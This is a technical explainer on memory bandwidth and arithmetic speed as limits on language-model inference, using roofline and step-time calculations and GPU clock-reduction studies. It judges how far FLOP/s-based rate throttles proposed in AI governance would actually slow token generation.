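# Memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed as limits on language-model inference, and what a rate throttle must constrain

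## What does a chip do when a language model answers?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. This happens on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and comparable products such as Google's TPUs. How fast the answer comes depends largely on how quickly the chip does arithmetic and how quickly it fetches numbers from memory.

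Engineers measure arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication. FLOP without the "/s" is a number of operations. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from or write to its memory. Proposals to limit how fast AI systems run usually set the cap in FLOP/s, so it matters which of the two speeds holds a model back.

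### Prefill and decode

Suppose someone sends a model a question with a long document attached. Software splits the text into tokens, and the chip runs them all through the network in one parallel pass. This phase, called prefill, produces the first token of the answer and the KV cache, which stores a "key" and a "value" for every token in every attention layer. The model uses these intermediate results to compute later tokens.

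Each further token needs its own pass through the network, which takes the newest token as input and produces the next one. This phase is called decode. The passes must run one after another because token 50 depends on token 49. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound, meaning limited by arithmetic speed, and decode as memory-bound, meaning limited by memory bandwidth. The two phases differ so much that operators often run them on separate servers. A user notices prefill as the wait before the first word and decode as the speed at which the rest appears. Reasoning models lengthen decode because they write out a long train of thought before the visible answer.

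The chip rereads the KV cache at every decode step, and the cache grows with every token. In Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, each token adds a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every one of the 80 layers, or about 330 kilobytes at two bytes per number. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the whole cache at 1.3 gigabytes (GB) for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. Agents, which work through a task over many turns and call tools, build up such long contexts. The software can keep the cache between turns so that prefill covers only the newly added tokens (*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, 2026), but decode still has to read the entries for the old ones.

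### Two operations per weight

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB. That is far more than the processor itself can hold, so the weights sit next to it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, in the same package as the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack of HBM3, the 2022 generation, delivers up to 819 GB per second, and a stack of HBM4, new in 2026, up to 2,048 GB per second. Nvidia's Rubin R100 has eight stacks. Large models often run on several chips, which raises both total bandwidth and total arithmetic speed.

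The processor die also has SRAM, which is much faster than external memory but holds much less. Cerebras and Groq tried to do without external memory by filling very large chips with SRAM. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew these chips, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. A GPU's SRAM is too small to hold the model's weights, so the GPU must move them from HBM to the arithmetic units again at every decode step.

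When a weight arrives, the chip multiplies it by a number that represents the current token and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. For 70 billion weights, the chip performs 140 billion operations and reads 140 billion bytes per token, or about one operation per byte. A modern AI chip can perform a few hundred operations in the time it needs to read one byte (engineers call this ratio the ridge point), so during decode for a single user, most of the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

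Prefill does much more arithmetic than decode with each weight it loads, because it applies that weight to every token of the input. The table compares prefill and decode for a prompt of 4,000 tokens and an answer that takes 500 decode steps. It leaves out the KV cache and the arithmetic of attention, the part of the network that reads the cache.

| | Prefill, 4,000 tokens | Decode, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
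| Passes through the network | 1 | 500 |
| Weight data read | 140 GB | 70,000 GB |
| Operations on the weights | 560 trillion | 70 trillion |
| Operations per byte read | 4,000 | 1 |

The answer takes an eighth of the arithmetic that the prompt took, and 500 times the memory traffic.

Chip design has become less suited to decode. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. Moving data also takes far more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM and a few picojoules for an operation on the chip.

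Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture of experts, the network contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts. Mixtral 8×7B, a smaller model, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them for any one token. When serving a single request, the chip therefore reads about 26 GB per step instead of 93 GB, and does about 26 billion operations. The bytes read and the operations fall in the same proportion, so the ratio is still one operation per byte.

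### One user's speed and the chip's output

A chip that served one person at a time would leave most of its arithmetic capacity unused, so operators batch requests. The software advances many requests together in one decode step, and the number of requests is the batch size. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them for the whole batch, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. Each request has its own KV cache, so the chip can't share that fetch across the batch.

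For the same 70-billion-weight model, a step with one request and a 4,000-token context reads about 141 GB and produces one token. A step with 32 such requests reads 140 GB of weights and 42 GB of caches and produces 32 tokens. If memory bandwidth alone limits speed, the larger step takes 29 percent longer, so each user gets tokens about 22 percent more slowly than a lone user would, but total output per second rises 25-fold.

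Batching helps much less at 128,000 tokens of context. The caches for 32 requests total nearly 1,400 GB, so a step takes more than eight times as long as it does for one request, and total output rises only about fourfold. With long contexts, reading the weights can become a minor part of decode time. For two open models of around 30 billion weights, with contexts of up to 244,000 tokens, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* estimates from hardware speeds, not timings, that attention over the full context takes 73 and 86 percent of decode time.

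Batching helps less with a mixture of experts, because different tokens go to different experts. With 32 requests in the batch, each of Mixtral's experts will probably receive at least one token, so the chip reads nearly all 93 GB of weights even though each token uses only 12.9 billion of them.

A chip's speed on a model has two measures. Single-stream speed is the number of tokens per second that one user or agent receives. Chip throughput is the number the chip produces for all its requests together. A limit can lower one without lowering the other. Suppose a cut in arithmetic forced the operator in the 4,000-token example to reduce the batch from 32 requests to 16. Throughput would fall by about 44 percent, but each remaining user would get tokens 13 percent faster because each step would read fewer caches. A short fixed delay in every step would instead slow every user, but the operator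 could recover throughput by adding requests to the batch, as long as memory had room for their caches.

A throttle should reduce single-stream speed if the concern is an agent that acts too quickly for people to follow. Reducing throughput matters more if the concern is a very large number of agents working at once.

### Why slow inference down?

Most rules based on computing power focus on training. The EU AI Act, for instance, singles out models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that an operator may be able to raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it by using more computation for inference. The essay also notes that this has limits, because many techniques for using extra inference stop helping at some point, and getting past that point takes substantial research.

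In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) link the risk from an AI system to both the quality of its output and the number of tokens it produces per unit of time. If the hardware slows down, the system either takes longer to do the same work, which gives people time to investigate, or keeps up its pace by switching to a weaker model.

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments impose hard caps of 10^20 FLOP/s on "the compute rate of AI model outputs" and 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any output. Operators would have to report models from 10^18 FLOP/s upwards. He wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he chooses to limit computation because people can measure and verify it, though he admits it is a very imperfect proxy for capability.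 He expects the rate cap to apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips get faster, and he says better algorithms might require lowering it.

The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s at full speed, since each performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 140 billion operations per token, the cap would let the 70-billion-weight model produce about 700 million tokens per second. One agent receiving 1,000 tokens per second from that model would use about a millionth of the cap. At its starting level, the cap therefore limits the combined output of a very large system but not the speed of a single stream. Aguirre's chapter also lists a separate hardware "speed limit" that would stop a model from running above a chosen inference speed, perhaps by restricting which chips may connect to one another, but gives no figure for it.

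Aguirre is not alone in using this unit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set numerical thresholds, and all four include one for total FLOP. Two of those four, Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also set a strict ceiling in FLOP/s, which in *A Narrow Path* is 10^19. The comparison does not separate ceilings for inference from ceilings for training. Two of the eight proposals also restrict a chip's FLOP rate or numerical precision as part of their hardware controls.

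### Throttles, quotas and sales thresholds

A rate throttle is a hardware or firmware mechanism that limits how fast a chip works. Several other controls resemble it but do something different.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes tamper-proof caps that shut a chip down or block it once it has performed a set number of operations. Such a cap limits total operations rather than their rate, so the chip can generate text at full speed until it reaches the cap. Cloud providers already limit each customer's requests and tokens per minute, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats these limits as a tool regulators could use. Their advantage is that they count tokens directly, but they are part of the provider's own software and don't constrain anyone running a model on their own chips.

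Export controls apply when a chip is sold. US rules set a threshold based mainly on arithmetic performance, and a chip designed to exceed it needs a licence for certain destinations. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under such rules. Once a buyer has a permitted chip, the threshold doesn't stop it from running at full speed, for any purpose, for as long as it lasts. A throttle can slow a chip already in use. Ma, Forzani and colleagues describe a processor that normally runs AI at full speed and slows only when a trusted authority or a detector on the chip triggers a mechanism that software cannot access. They have tested this in a simulator of Nvidia's A100, not on a physical chip.

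A regulator could define either the throttle or the sales threshold in FLOP/s. Ma, Forzani and colleagues call throttling the arithmetic "a natural first instinct" but turn to the memory system instead, partly because changing the arithmetic pipeline would cost more and disturb other programs more. A FLOP/s limit also might not slow what its designers intend, because a chip serving a single agent already leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused during decode.

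## How do you calculate whether arithmetic or memory sets the speed?

Four numbers are enough to estimate roughly how far a throttle could cut a chip's arithmetic speed before generation slowed: the operations the work requires, the bytes it must move to or from memory, the chip's peak FLOP/s, and its memory bandwidth. The usual way to combine them comes from *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009).

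### The roofline

Every program has an arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves from memory. One of the processors in the 2009 article, AMD's Opteron X2, could read 15 billion bytes and perform 17.6 billion operations per second. A program with an intensity of 1 could reach only 15 billion operations per second on it, because the data arrived no faster. At an intensity of 2, the memory could have fed 30 billion operations, so the arithmetic units set the limit at 17.6 billion. In general:

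> attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Plotted against intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and then stays flat. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Programs to the left of this point are memory-bound, and programs to the right are compute-bound.

AMD's next processor, the Opteron X4, had slightly more than four times the X2's arithmetic speed and the same peak memory bandwidth. This raised the ridge point from about 1 to 4.4, and programs with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the extra arithmetic speed. A throttle that slowed an X4's arithmetic to the X2's level would therefore not slow those programs.

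Williams and colleagues used the term "operational intensity" where most papers on language models use "arithmetic intensity", because they wanted to count only the bytes that come from DRAM, not those supplied by the processor's caches. The calculations below count bytes the same way. Williams and colleagues checked the roofline with four programs on four computers, and all 16 results stayed within the bounds.

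### The time of one decode step

For a language model it is easier to work in time than in FLOP/s. The chip needs a certain time for a decode step's arithmetic and a certain time for its reading. If it does both at once, the longer of the two is the length of the step:

> step time = the greater of 2NB ÷ F and (wN + BK) ÷ M

N is the number of weights, w the bytes per weight, B the batch size, K the size in bytes of one request's KV cache, F the chip's peak FLOP/s, and M its memory bandwidth. The factor of 2 is the number of operations per weight per token.

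The batch size multiplies the arithmetic and the caches but not the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from a version of the calculation that omits the caches. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research group, include the caches and add a term for delays that the chip cannot hide. Engineers use the same byte count to judge new software. For example, *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a method that reads only about 12 percent of the cache, and uses the count to put the largest possible speedup at about 8.3-fold. The method approaches that limit only when the caches are much larger than the weights.

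### A 70-billion-weight model on an H100

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) lists Nvidia's H100 with 80 GB of HBM, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second and a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. That peak is the "dense" figure. Datasheets may quote twice as much for a sparsity mode, which skips some of the weights in a fixed pattern, but deployed language models don't use that mode, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026). A cap in FLOP/s would have to specify the precision and whether it uses the dense or the sparse figure.

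Suppose the chip runs a dense model of 70 billion weights, where "dense" means that every token uses every weight. At 16 bits the weights wouldn't fit. At 8 bits they take 70 GB. For one user, leaving out the KV cache:

- Reading: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB per second = 20.9 milliseconds (ms).
- Arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 1,979 trillion per second = 0.07 ms.

The user gets at most 48 tokens per second, and reading the weights takes about 295 times as long as the arithmetic. If a throttle cut the arithmetic speed to a hundredth, the arithmetic would take 7 ms, and the chip could still finish it while reading the weights.

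Larger batches use up this slack:

| Batch size | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Step time | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 20.9 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 32 | 20.9 ms | 2.3 ms | 20.9 ms | 48 | 1,530 |
| 295 | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 48 | 14,100 |
| 590 | 20.9 ms | 41.7 ms | 41.7 ms | 24 | 14,100 |

If a throttle halved the arithmetic speed, the first two rows would not change. In the third row, each user's speed would fall to 24 tokens per second. The operator could restore it to 48 by cutting the batch to about 148, but the chip's total throughput would be half what it was without the throttle.

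The two times are equal at a batch size of wF ÷ 2M. This doesn't depend on the number of weights, so a larger dense model has the same crossover. The H100's crossover is about 295 at both 8 and 16 bits, because 16-bit weights take twice the bytes and the chip does 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed. Storing the weights at 4 bits while calculating at 8 bits halves the crossover, which Yuan and Long give as 148 users. Other data-centre chips have fairly similar ridge points. The H100's is 591 operations per byte at 8 bits, and Yuan and Long list 412 for Nvidia's H200, 584 for its B200 and 626 for Google's TPU v7.

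Prefill follows the same formula, with the number of tokens in the prompt replacing the number of requests in the batch. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the 560 trillion operations take 283 ms at full speed, while reading the weights takes 21 ms, so halving the arithmetic speed would double the wait for the first word.

In this simplest case, Erdil finds that the crossover is also the best batch size for an operator with enough requests. Shrinking the batch below the crossover raises the cost per token and doesn't speed up generation. If the batch is larger than the crossover, every user waits longer for each token, and the cost per token stays the same. An operator running at the crossover would therefore lose output from any cut in arithmetic speed. But Erdil adds that when a model runs on several chips, the traffic between them grows with the batch, which favours batches below the crossover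 when speed matters. The KV cache can limit the batch to an even smaller size.

### When the caches fill the memory

By Singh's figures, Llama 3 70B, a dense model of this size, needs 163,840 bytes of cache per token at 8 bits. A request with 4,000 tokens of context holds 0.66 GB. The caches have to share the H100's memory with the weights, which limits the batch:

> largest batch = (memory − weights − working space) ÷ cache per request

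The weights leave 10 GB of memory. Even with no working space, that holds only 15 requests of 4,000 tokens, about a twentieth of the crossover batch, or a single request of 61,000 tokens. The software also has to pack the caches tightly. Singh reports that older systems wasted 60 to 80 percent of their cache memory by reserving space for each request in advance, and that allocating it in small blocks cuts the waste to below 4 percent.

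With 15 requests, the chip reads 79.8 GB per step, which takes 23.8 ms. The arithmetic takes 1.1 ms, including attention's operations on the caches. By this calculation, a throttle could cut the H100's arithmetic speed by 95 percent without lengthening the step.

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, enough for the weights and about 870 such requests. Spreading the model over eight chips divides the reading time and the arithmetic time by the same number, so the weights-only crossover stays at 295 requests, a batch that now fits in memory. However, each additional request has its own cache to read, so it adds 0.20 ms of reading and only 0.08 ms of arithmetic, measured in single-chip time. Total reading time therefore exceeds total arithmetic time at any batch size. The two can be equal only if contexts are shorter than about 1,500 tokens.

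Singh proves that as the batch grows, the arithmetic intensity of the whole step rises towards a fixed ceiling, which falls as the context gets longer. For Llama 3 70B with a 16-bit cache and 128,000 tokens of context, the ceiling is 11.3 operations per byte, far below the H100's ridge point of 295 for 16-bit arithmetic. The ceiling depends on the design of the model's attention. DeepSeek's models compress the cache and perform much more arithmetic on each byte of it, and Erdil expects arithmetic to limit them more readily at long contexts.

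Other large models are also limited by memory bandwidth at moderate batch sizes. Davies and colleagues calculate an intensity of 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3 with 32 requests. Both are well below the ridge point of about 560 for their reference chip, which is modelled on Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Measurements also show that batching has diminishing returns. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), quadrupling the batch size for a mixture-of-experts model from Tencent on the same hardware raised generation throughput 2.29-fold. Throughput would have risen fourfold if reading a fixed set of weights had taken all the time.

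It's less clear how often capacity, rather than bandwidth, stops the batch from growing. Erdil holds that efficient setups on Nvidia hardware rarely run short of memory, and notes that an H100 needs about 24 ms just to read its full 80 GB. An operator who wants to give each user more than 42 tokens per second therefore cannot read a full memory at every step. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, treats capacity as a separate limit and finds that it is the first limit reached in one common way of spreading a DeepSeek model over a cluster of H20s. The difference depends partly on the chosen token speed, since an operator who accepts slower tokens will fill more of the memory. In both accounts, memory limits the batch before arithmetic does.

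### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of arithmetic depends on how many experts each token uses, but the amount of data read from memory depends on how many different experts the whole batch uses.

Suppose a layer has E experts and sends each token to k of them. If every expert is equally likely, a given token misses a given expert with probability 1 − k/E. All B tokens in the batch miss it with probability (1 − k/E)^B. The chip has to read the expert in every other case, so:

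> expected share of experts read = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

Erdil and Liu both use this formula. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, plus a shared expert that every token uses. The next table compares the formula's results for the 256 experts, with 8-bit weights, with its results for a dense model.

| Batch size | Share of experts read | Operations per byte of expert weights read | Operations per byte in a dense model |
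|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 22% | 2.2 | 16 |
| 32 | 64% | 3.1 | 64 |
| 64 | 87% | 4.6 | 128 |
| 256 | almost 100% | 16 | 512 |

When the batch is small, each added request mostly requires reading the weights of more experts, so the arithmetic intensity barely rises. Once the batch uses nearly all the experts, further requests share weights that are already being read, but each token still uses only one expert in 32. The expert weights therefore need a batch 32 times as large as a dense model's to reach the crossover, or about 9,450 requests on an H100.

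The factor is smaller for the whole model, because every token uses the attention weights and some others. Liu divides the model's 671 billion weights by the 37 billion that each token uses and gets about 18, which would put the H100's crossover near 5,400 requests. Yuan and Long use the full factor of 32 but assume 4-bit weights, and get about 4,700 requests. All of these figures leave out the KV cache.

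Batches of that size don't fit on an ordinary server. Yuan and Long, who argue for a cheaper decode chip with ordinary DRAM, put the limit for eight GPUs at roughly 2,200 requests of 32,000 tokens. That looks far too high. Liu gives 70 kilobytes of cache per token for this family of models, so each request of that length needs over 2 GB. Eight H100s have about 240 GB left after loading the 4-bit weights, enough for about 100 requests. This lower limit strengthens their point that a single server cannot reach the crossover with a model like this.

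In practice, tokens are not spread evenly across experts. If some experts are more popular, the batch uses fewer of them in total, but the chip that holds the popular ones may have more to read and calculate than the other chips, which have to wait for it. Liu warns that the slowest chip then sets the step time and the averages are no longer meaningful.

### Reading utilisation figures

Operators often report what share of a chip's peak FLOP/s their work achieves. They can do the same for bandwidth. If a step takes time t, the two shares are:

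- arithmetic utilisation = operations ÷ (t × peak FLOP/s)
- bandwidth utilisation = bytes ÷ (t × memory bandwidth)

Dividing the first by the second removes t and leaves an identity:

> arithmetic utilisation ÷ bandwidth utilisation = arithmetic intensity ÷ ridge point

For the 70-billion-weight model with one user, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 591, or 0.34 percent. Even at 80 percent of its bandwidth, the H100 would use only 0.27 percent of its arithmetic. With 15 requests of 4,000 tokens, the intensity is 28 and arithmetic utilisation rises to 3.8 percent. Better software could raise it only a little further, because bandwidth utilisation can't exceed 100 percent. Yuan and Long calculate that a server with eight H100s used about 0.6 percent of its peak 16-bit arithmetic speed when it produced 620 tokens per second from DeepSeek-R1.

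Such a figure doesn't prove that memory limits the chip, because the identity holds at any speed, including when the chip is waiting for something else. Someone choosing a throttle level also needs the bandwidth figure. Liu's rule of thumb is that bandwidth utilisation above 70 percent during decode means the system is near its memory limit, while utilisation below 40 percent means the time is going somewhere outside the calculation. He presents these thresholds as engineers' experience that still needs testing.

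### What the calculation leaves out

The formula compares totals for the whole step, but a chip alternates between multiplications with the weights and attention over the caches. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* applies the comparison to each operation separately. Above the critical batch size, the multiplications with the weights are compute-bound, while attention remains memory-bound.

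The two methods can give very different estimates of a throttle's effect. For eight H100s serving 600 requests of 4,000 tokens each, ignoring communication between the chips, a step needs 17.3 ms of reading and 5.7 ms of arithmetic in total. By these totals, halving the arithmetic speed should change nothing. Calculated separately, the weights take 5.3 ms, limited by arithmetic, and the caches take 14.7 ms, limited by reading, so the step takes about 20 ms. Halving the arithmetic speed then raises the time for the weights to 10.6 ms and lengthens the whole step by 27 percent. Singh's result that long contexts keep decode memory-bound is true of the totals, but an arithmetic throttle could still slow a large batch.

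Even within one operation, the chip may not fully overlap reading with arithmetic. Liu therefore calculates a range for the step time, from the longer of the two times (full overlap) to their sum (no overlap). For the single H100 with 15 requests, the range is 23.8 to 25.0 ms. A throttle that slowed arithmetic to a tenth of its normal speed would widen it to between 23.8 and 35.2 ms. Liu thinks the sum is the more realistic estimate for a single user, because each layer has to wait for the one before it, which leaves little to overlap.

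Software also has to be optimised to approach peak bandwidth. On the Opteron X2, Williams and colleagues found that programs without two common memory optimisations got 4.8 instead of 15 billion bytes per second. A chip that reads memory below its rated bandwidth has more time to finish its arithmetic, so a throttle on arithmetic would have to be stricter to have a noticeable effect.

Part of a step is spent waiting rather than reading memory or doing arithmetic. The chip can sit idle between operations until the host processor launches the next one, which helps explain why Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured only 27 percent of peak bandwidth for a 7-billion-weight model serving one user on an H100. Chips that share a model also wait for one another's results. Slower arithmetic units don't lengthen these delays, so a given cut in arithmetic speed lengthens the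 step by a smaller percentage when the delays take up more of it.

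## How much does token generation slow when arithmetic is cut?

Suppose a throttle cuts an H100's arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth. The step-time formula predicts that decode for the dense 70-billion-weight model will slow only once arithmetic falls below about B/295 of its peak speed, where B is the batch size. That threshold is 0.3 percent of peak for one request, 5 percent for a batch of 16 and 22 percent for a batch of 64. Below it, each further halving of arithmetic speed doubles the step time.

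| Batch size | Decode slows below | Step time at half the arithmetic speed | At a tenth | At a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% of peak | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| 16 | 5% | unchanged | unchanged | 5.4 times as long |
| 64 | 22% | unchanged | 2.2 times as long | 22 times as long |
| 295 | 100% | twice as long | 10 times as long | 100 times as long |

The table leaves out the KV caches. Reading them takes the same time with or without the throttle, so including them would make the percentage slowdowns smaller.

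Researchers have tested how cutting arithmetic affects token generation, mostly in search of energy savings or cheaper chips. Some lower the clock of a real GPU's cores while its memory runs at full speed, and others simulate a chip with fewer cores. Both methods reduce more than matrix arithmetic, because each core also contains vector units, which compute functions such as the softmax in attention, some SRAM, and the circuits that request data from memory. A throttle that slowed only matrix arithmetic should therefore slow token generation less than these tests show, provided the software keeps the chip busy.

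### Lowering the clock of an H200

In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) ran five models of about 4 billion weights on a single H200. They set the core clock to five levels between 390 and 1,980 MHz. Batches ranged from 1 to 32 requests, and each request started from a one-token prompt and generated between about 1,000 and 64,000 tokens. Two of the models use grouped-query attention, the common design where several attention heads share the same keys and values. One compresses its KV cache, as DeepSeek's models do. The other two replace most of their attention layers with layers that store a fixed amount of data regardless of text length.

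The H200's ridge point is 206 operations per byte at 16 bits, so the predicted threshold for a batch of 32 is 16 percent of peak. The lowest clock in the experiment is 20 percent of the highest, so if the simple prediction were right, none of the settings would have slowed decode.

For outputs of about 1,000 tokens, lowering the clock to 780 MHz, or 39 percent of its maximum, reduced throughput by about 1 percent or less at every batch size, except that one grouped-query model lost 4 percent with 32 requests. At 390 MHz, both grouped-query models lost some speed even with a single request, while the other three did not. One of the models with fixed-size storage stayed within 5 percent of full speed at 390 MHz even with 32 requests.

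Lower clock speeds did slow generation for large batches with long outputs. With at least 16 requests and outputs of 16,000 tokens, the grouped-query models needed a clock speed of 1,590 MHz to stay within 5 percent of full speed, and the model with the compressed cache needed 1,185 MHz. The formula implies that a lower clock speed should matter less as context grows, because a longer context adds more reading from memory than arithmetic.

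The software also helps explain why throughput held for short outputs at the lower clock. Ma and colleagues used vLLM, a popular program for serving models, in a mode where the host processor launches each kernel (one GPU program, such as a matrix multiplication) separately. With outputs of about 1,000 tokens and the default clock, the GPU ran kernels less than half of the time and was otherwise idle until the next launch. The lower clock slowed the kernels, but the extra running time replaced idle time instead of adding to the total.

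Kernels that fill less than half of a step can take twice as long without lengthening it. The kernels may therefore have slowed considerably at 780 MHz despite the loss of only 1 percent, and an operator whose software leaves no gaps between kernels might lose much more. Ma and colleagues expect such software to change how speed responds to the clock. They also tested only dense models on one GPU, and a model with 4 billion weights spends less time reading weights than a large one, so launch delays can take up a larger share of each step.

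### Time spent waiting for launches

Chen measured this waiting time directly by running three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, one request at a time. With a context of about 2,000 tokens, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 27 percent of peak bandwidth on an H100, 31 percent on an A100 and 81 percent on an L4, a small GPU that reads 300 GB per second.

In ten repeated runs on the H100, a step took 14.8 ms on average. Reading everything at peak bandwidth would have taken 4.6 ms, and doing the arithmetic at peak speed would have taken about 0.015 ms. For most of the step, neither memory bandwidth nor arithmetic speed was the limit.

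Chen then turned on CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of kernels once and launches them all together. If launch delays were the problem, this would speed up the H100 but barely affect the L4, whose kernels take long enough for the host to keep up. The H100 ran 1.26 times as fast and the L4 1.03 times as fast. The H100's step time fell to 11.8 ms, which still corresponds to only 39 percent of peak bandwidth, so launch delays explain only part of the gap. With software like this, even a cut in memory bandwidth would slow decode less than proportionally.

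Better software recovers much of the remaining speed. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, a similar serving program, reached 64 to 65 percent of the bandwidth limit on a B200, which has more than twice the H100's bandwidth, and 73 to 74 percent on an RTX 5090. Both programs used CUDA Graphs and handled a single request. A regulator who set a throttle level by testing slow software would underestimate how much the throttle slows an operator with fast software.

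Launch delays may also have distorted the results in *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (2025). Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic lowered the core clock of an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, from 2,842 to 180 MHz, about a sixteenth of its original speed. Total response time rose by only 1 to 6 percent for models of 1 to 32 billion weights and batches of up to eight. Decode took 77 to 91 percent of the time, which leaves up to 23 percent for prefill. In the test with the longest prompts, about 340 tokens on average, prefill should have taken several times as long at the lowest clock, raising the total by far more than 6 percent. Something other than arithmetic probably limited speed in both phases, so the result is weak evidence about how a throttle would affect well-optimised software.

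### How busy are the arithmetic units?

A GPU's performance counters can show how much of its compute capacity is unused, without a change in clock speed. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, read these counters on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with slightly faster memory. They ran four models of 8 to 32 billion weights on vLLM. At batch sizes of one to eight, multiplying by the weights used 64 percent of the chip's memory bandwidth on average and 7.9 percent of its compute throughput.

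The 7.9 percent slowdown confirms that memory is the tighter limit, but it is far larger than the formula implies. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that useful arithmetic came to only about 0.11 percent of peak for one multiplication in an 8-billion-weight model serving a single request.

They attribute the difference to padding. The H100's matrix instructions work on at least 64 rows at a time, but each request supplies only one row during decode. With a single request, the chip fills the other 63 rows with zeros and multiplies those too. A throttle slows this wasted work as much as the useful work. If the cores already use 7.9 percent of their throughput, cutting their speed to below about 8 percent of full speed must slow the multiplications, even if reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly.

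The amount of padding may depend on how the software arranges the multiplication. On the H200, Ma and colleagues counted about 8 operations per byte for a single request instead of 1, which suggests padding to 8 rather than 64. That would put the threshold near 4 percent. If the threshold is 4 to 8 percent, the predicted 0.3 percent is too low for one request by a factor of ten or more, but arithmetic speed could still be cut very far before token generation slowed.

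The margin shrinks quickly as the batch grows. With 32 requests, Siavashi and colleagues found the cores 52 percent busy during the weight multiplications of the 8-billion-weight model, about 72 percent busy for the two larger dense models, and 34 percent busy for a mixture-of-experts model. The formula gives 15 percent for this chip. Halving the speed of the cores should therefore slow the multiplications in the two larger dense models, even though the formula predicts no slowdown at this batch size. The counter tracks the busiest part of a core, which may not be the multipliers, so a throttle on matrix arithmetic alone might have less effect.

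These measurements also suggest why the H200 slowed on long outputs. Compute use was between 0.12 and 0.26 of memory use for the weight multiplications at small batch sizes, but 0.84 for attention. Attention performs few multiplications per byte of cache, but its kernel spends much of its time synchronising groups of threads and on other short waits inside the core. Those waits probably lengthen when the clock slows. As outputs get longer, attention takes up more of each step and fills the gaps between kernels. Cutting the clock by around a fifth could then start to slow generation, and the grouped-query models on the H200 reached their limit at close to that cut. This is an inference from two experiments with different chips and models, and nobody has tested it directly.

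### Simulating a chip with fewer cores

A simulation can leave out launch delays and change one part of the chip at a time. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, includes simulations of an H100 with different numbers of cores. The simulated workload was BLOOM-176B, an open dense model from 2022, running at 16 bits on eight chips with 64 requests of 1,024 tokens each. Cutting the cores from 132 to 108 (18 percent) lengthened decode by about 2 percent, and halving the compute capacity lengthened it by 22 percent.

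The 22 percent loss from halving the chip's compute is small, but larger than the formula predicts. At a batch size of 64 the threshold is 22 percent of peak, so half of peak should have been more than enough. Counting the caches makes the mismatch larger. BLOOM's weights are 352 GB and the 64 caches about 263 GB. Eight H100s need about 23 ms to read all of this and 2.8 ms for the arithmetic. Halving compute doubles the arithmetic time to 5.7 ms, which is still far less than the reading time. Even if the chips never read memory and did arithmetic at the same time, the step would take only 11 percent longer.

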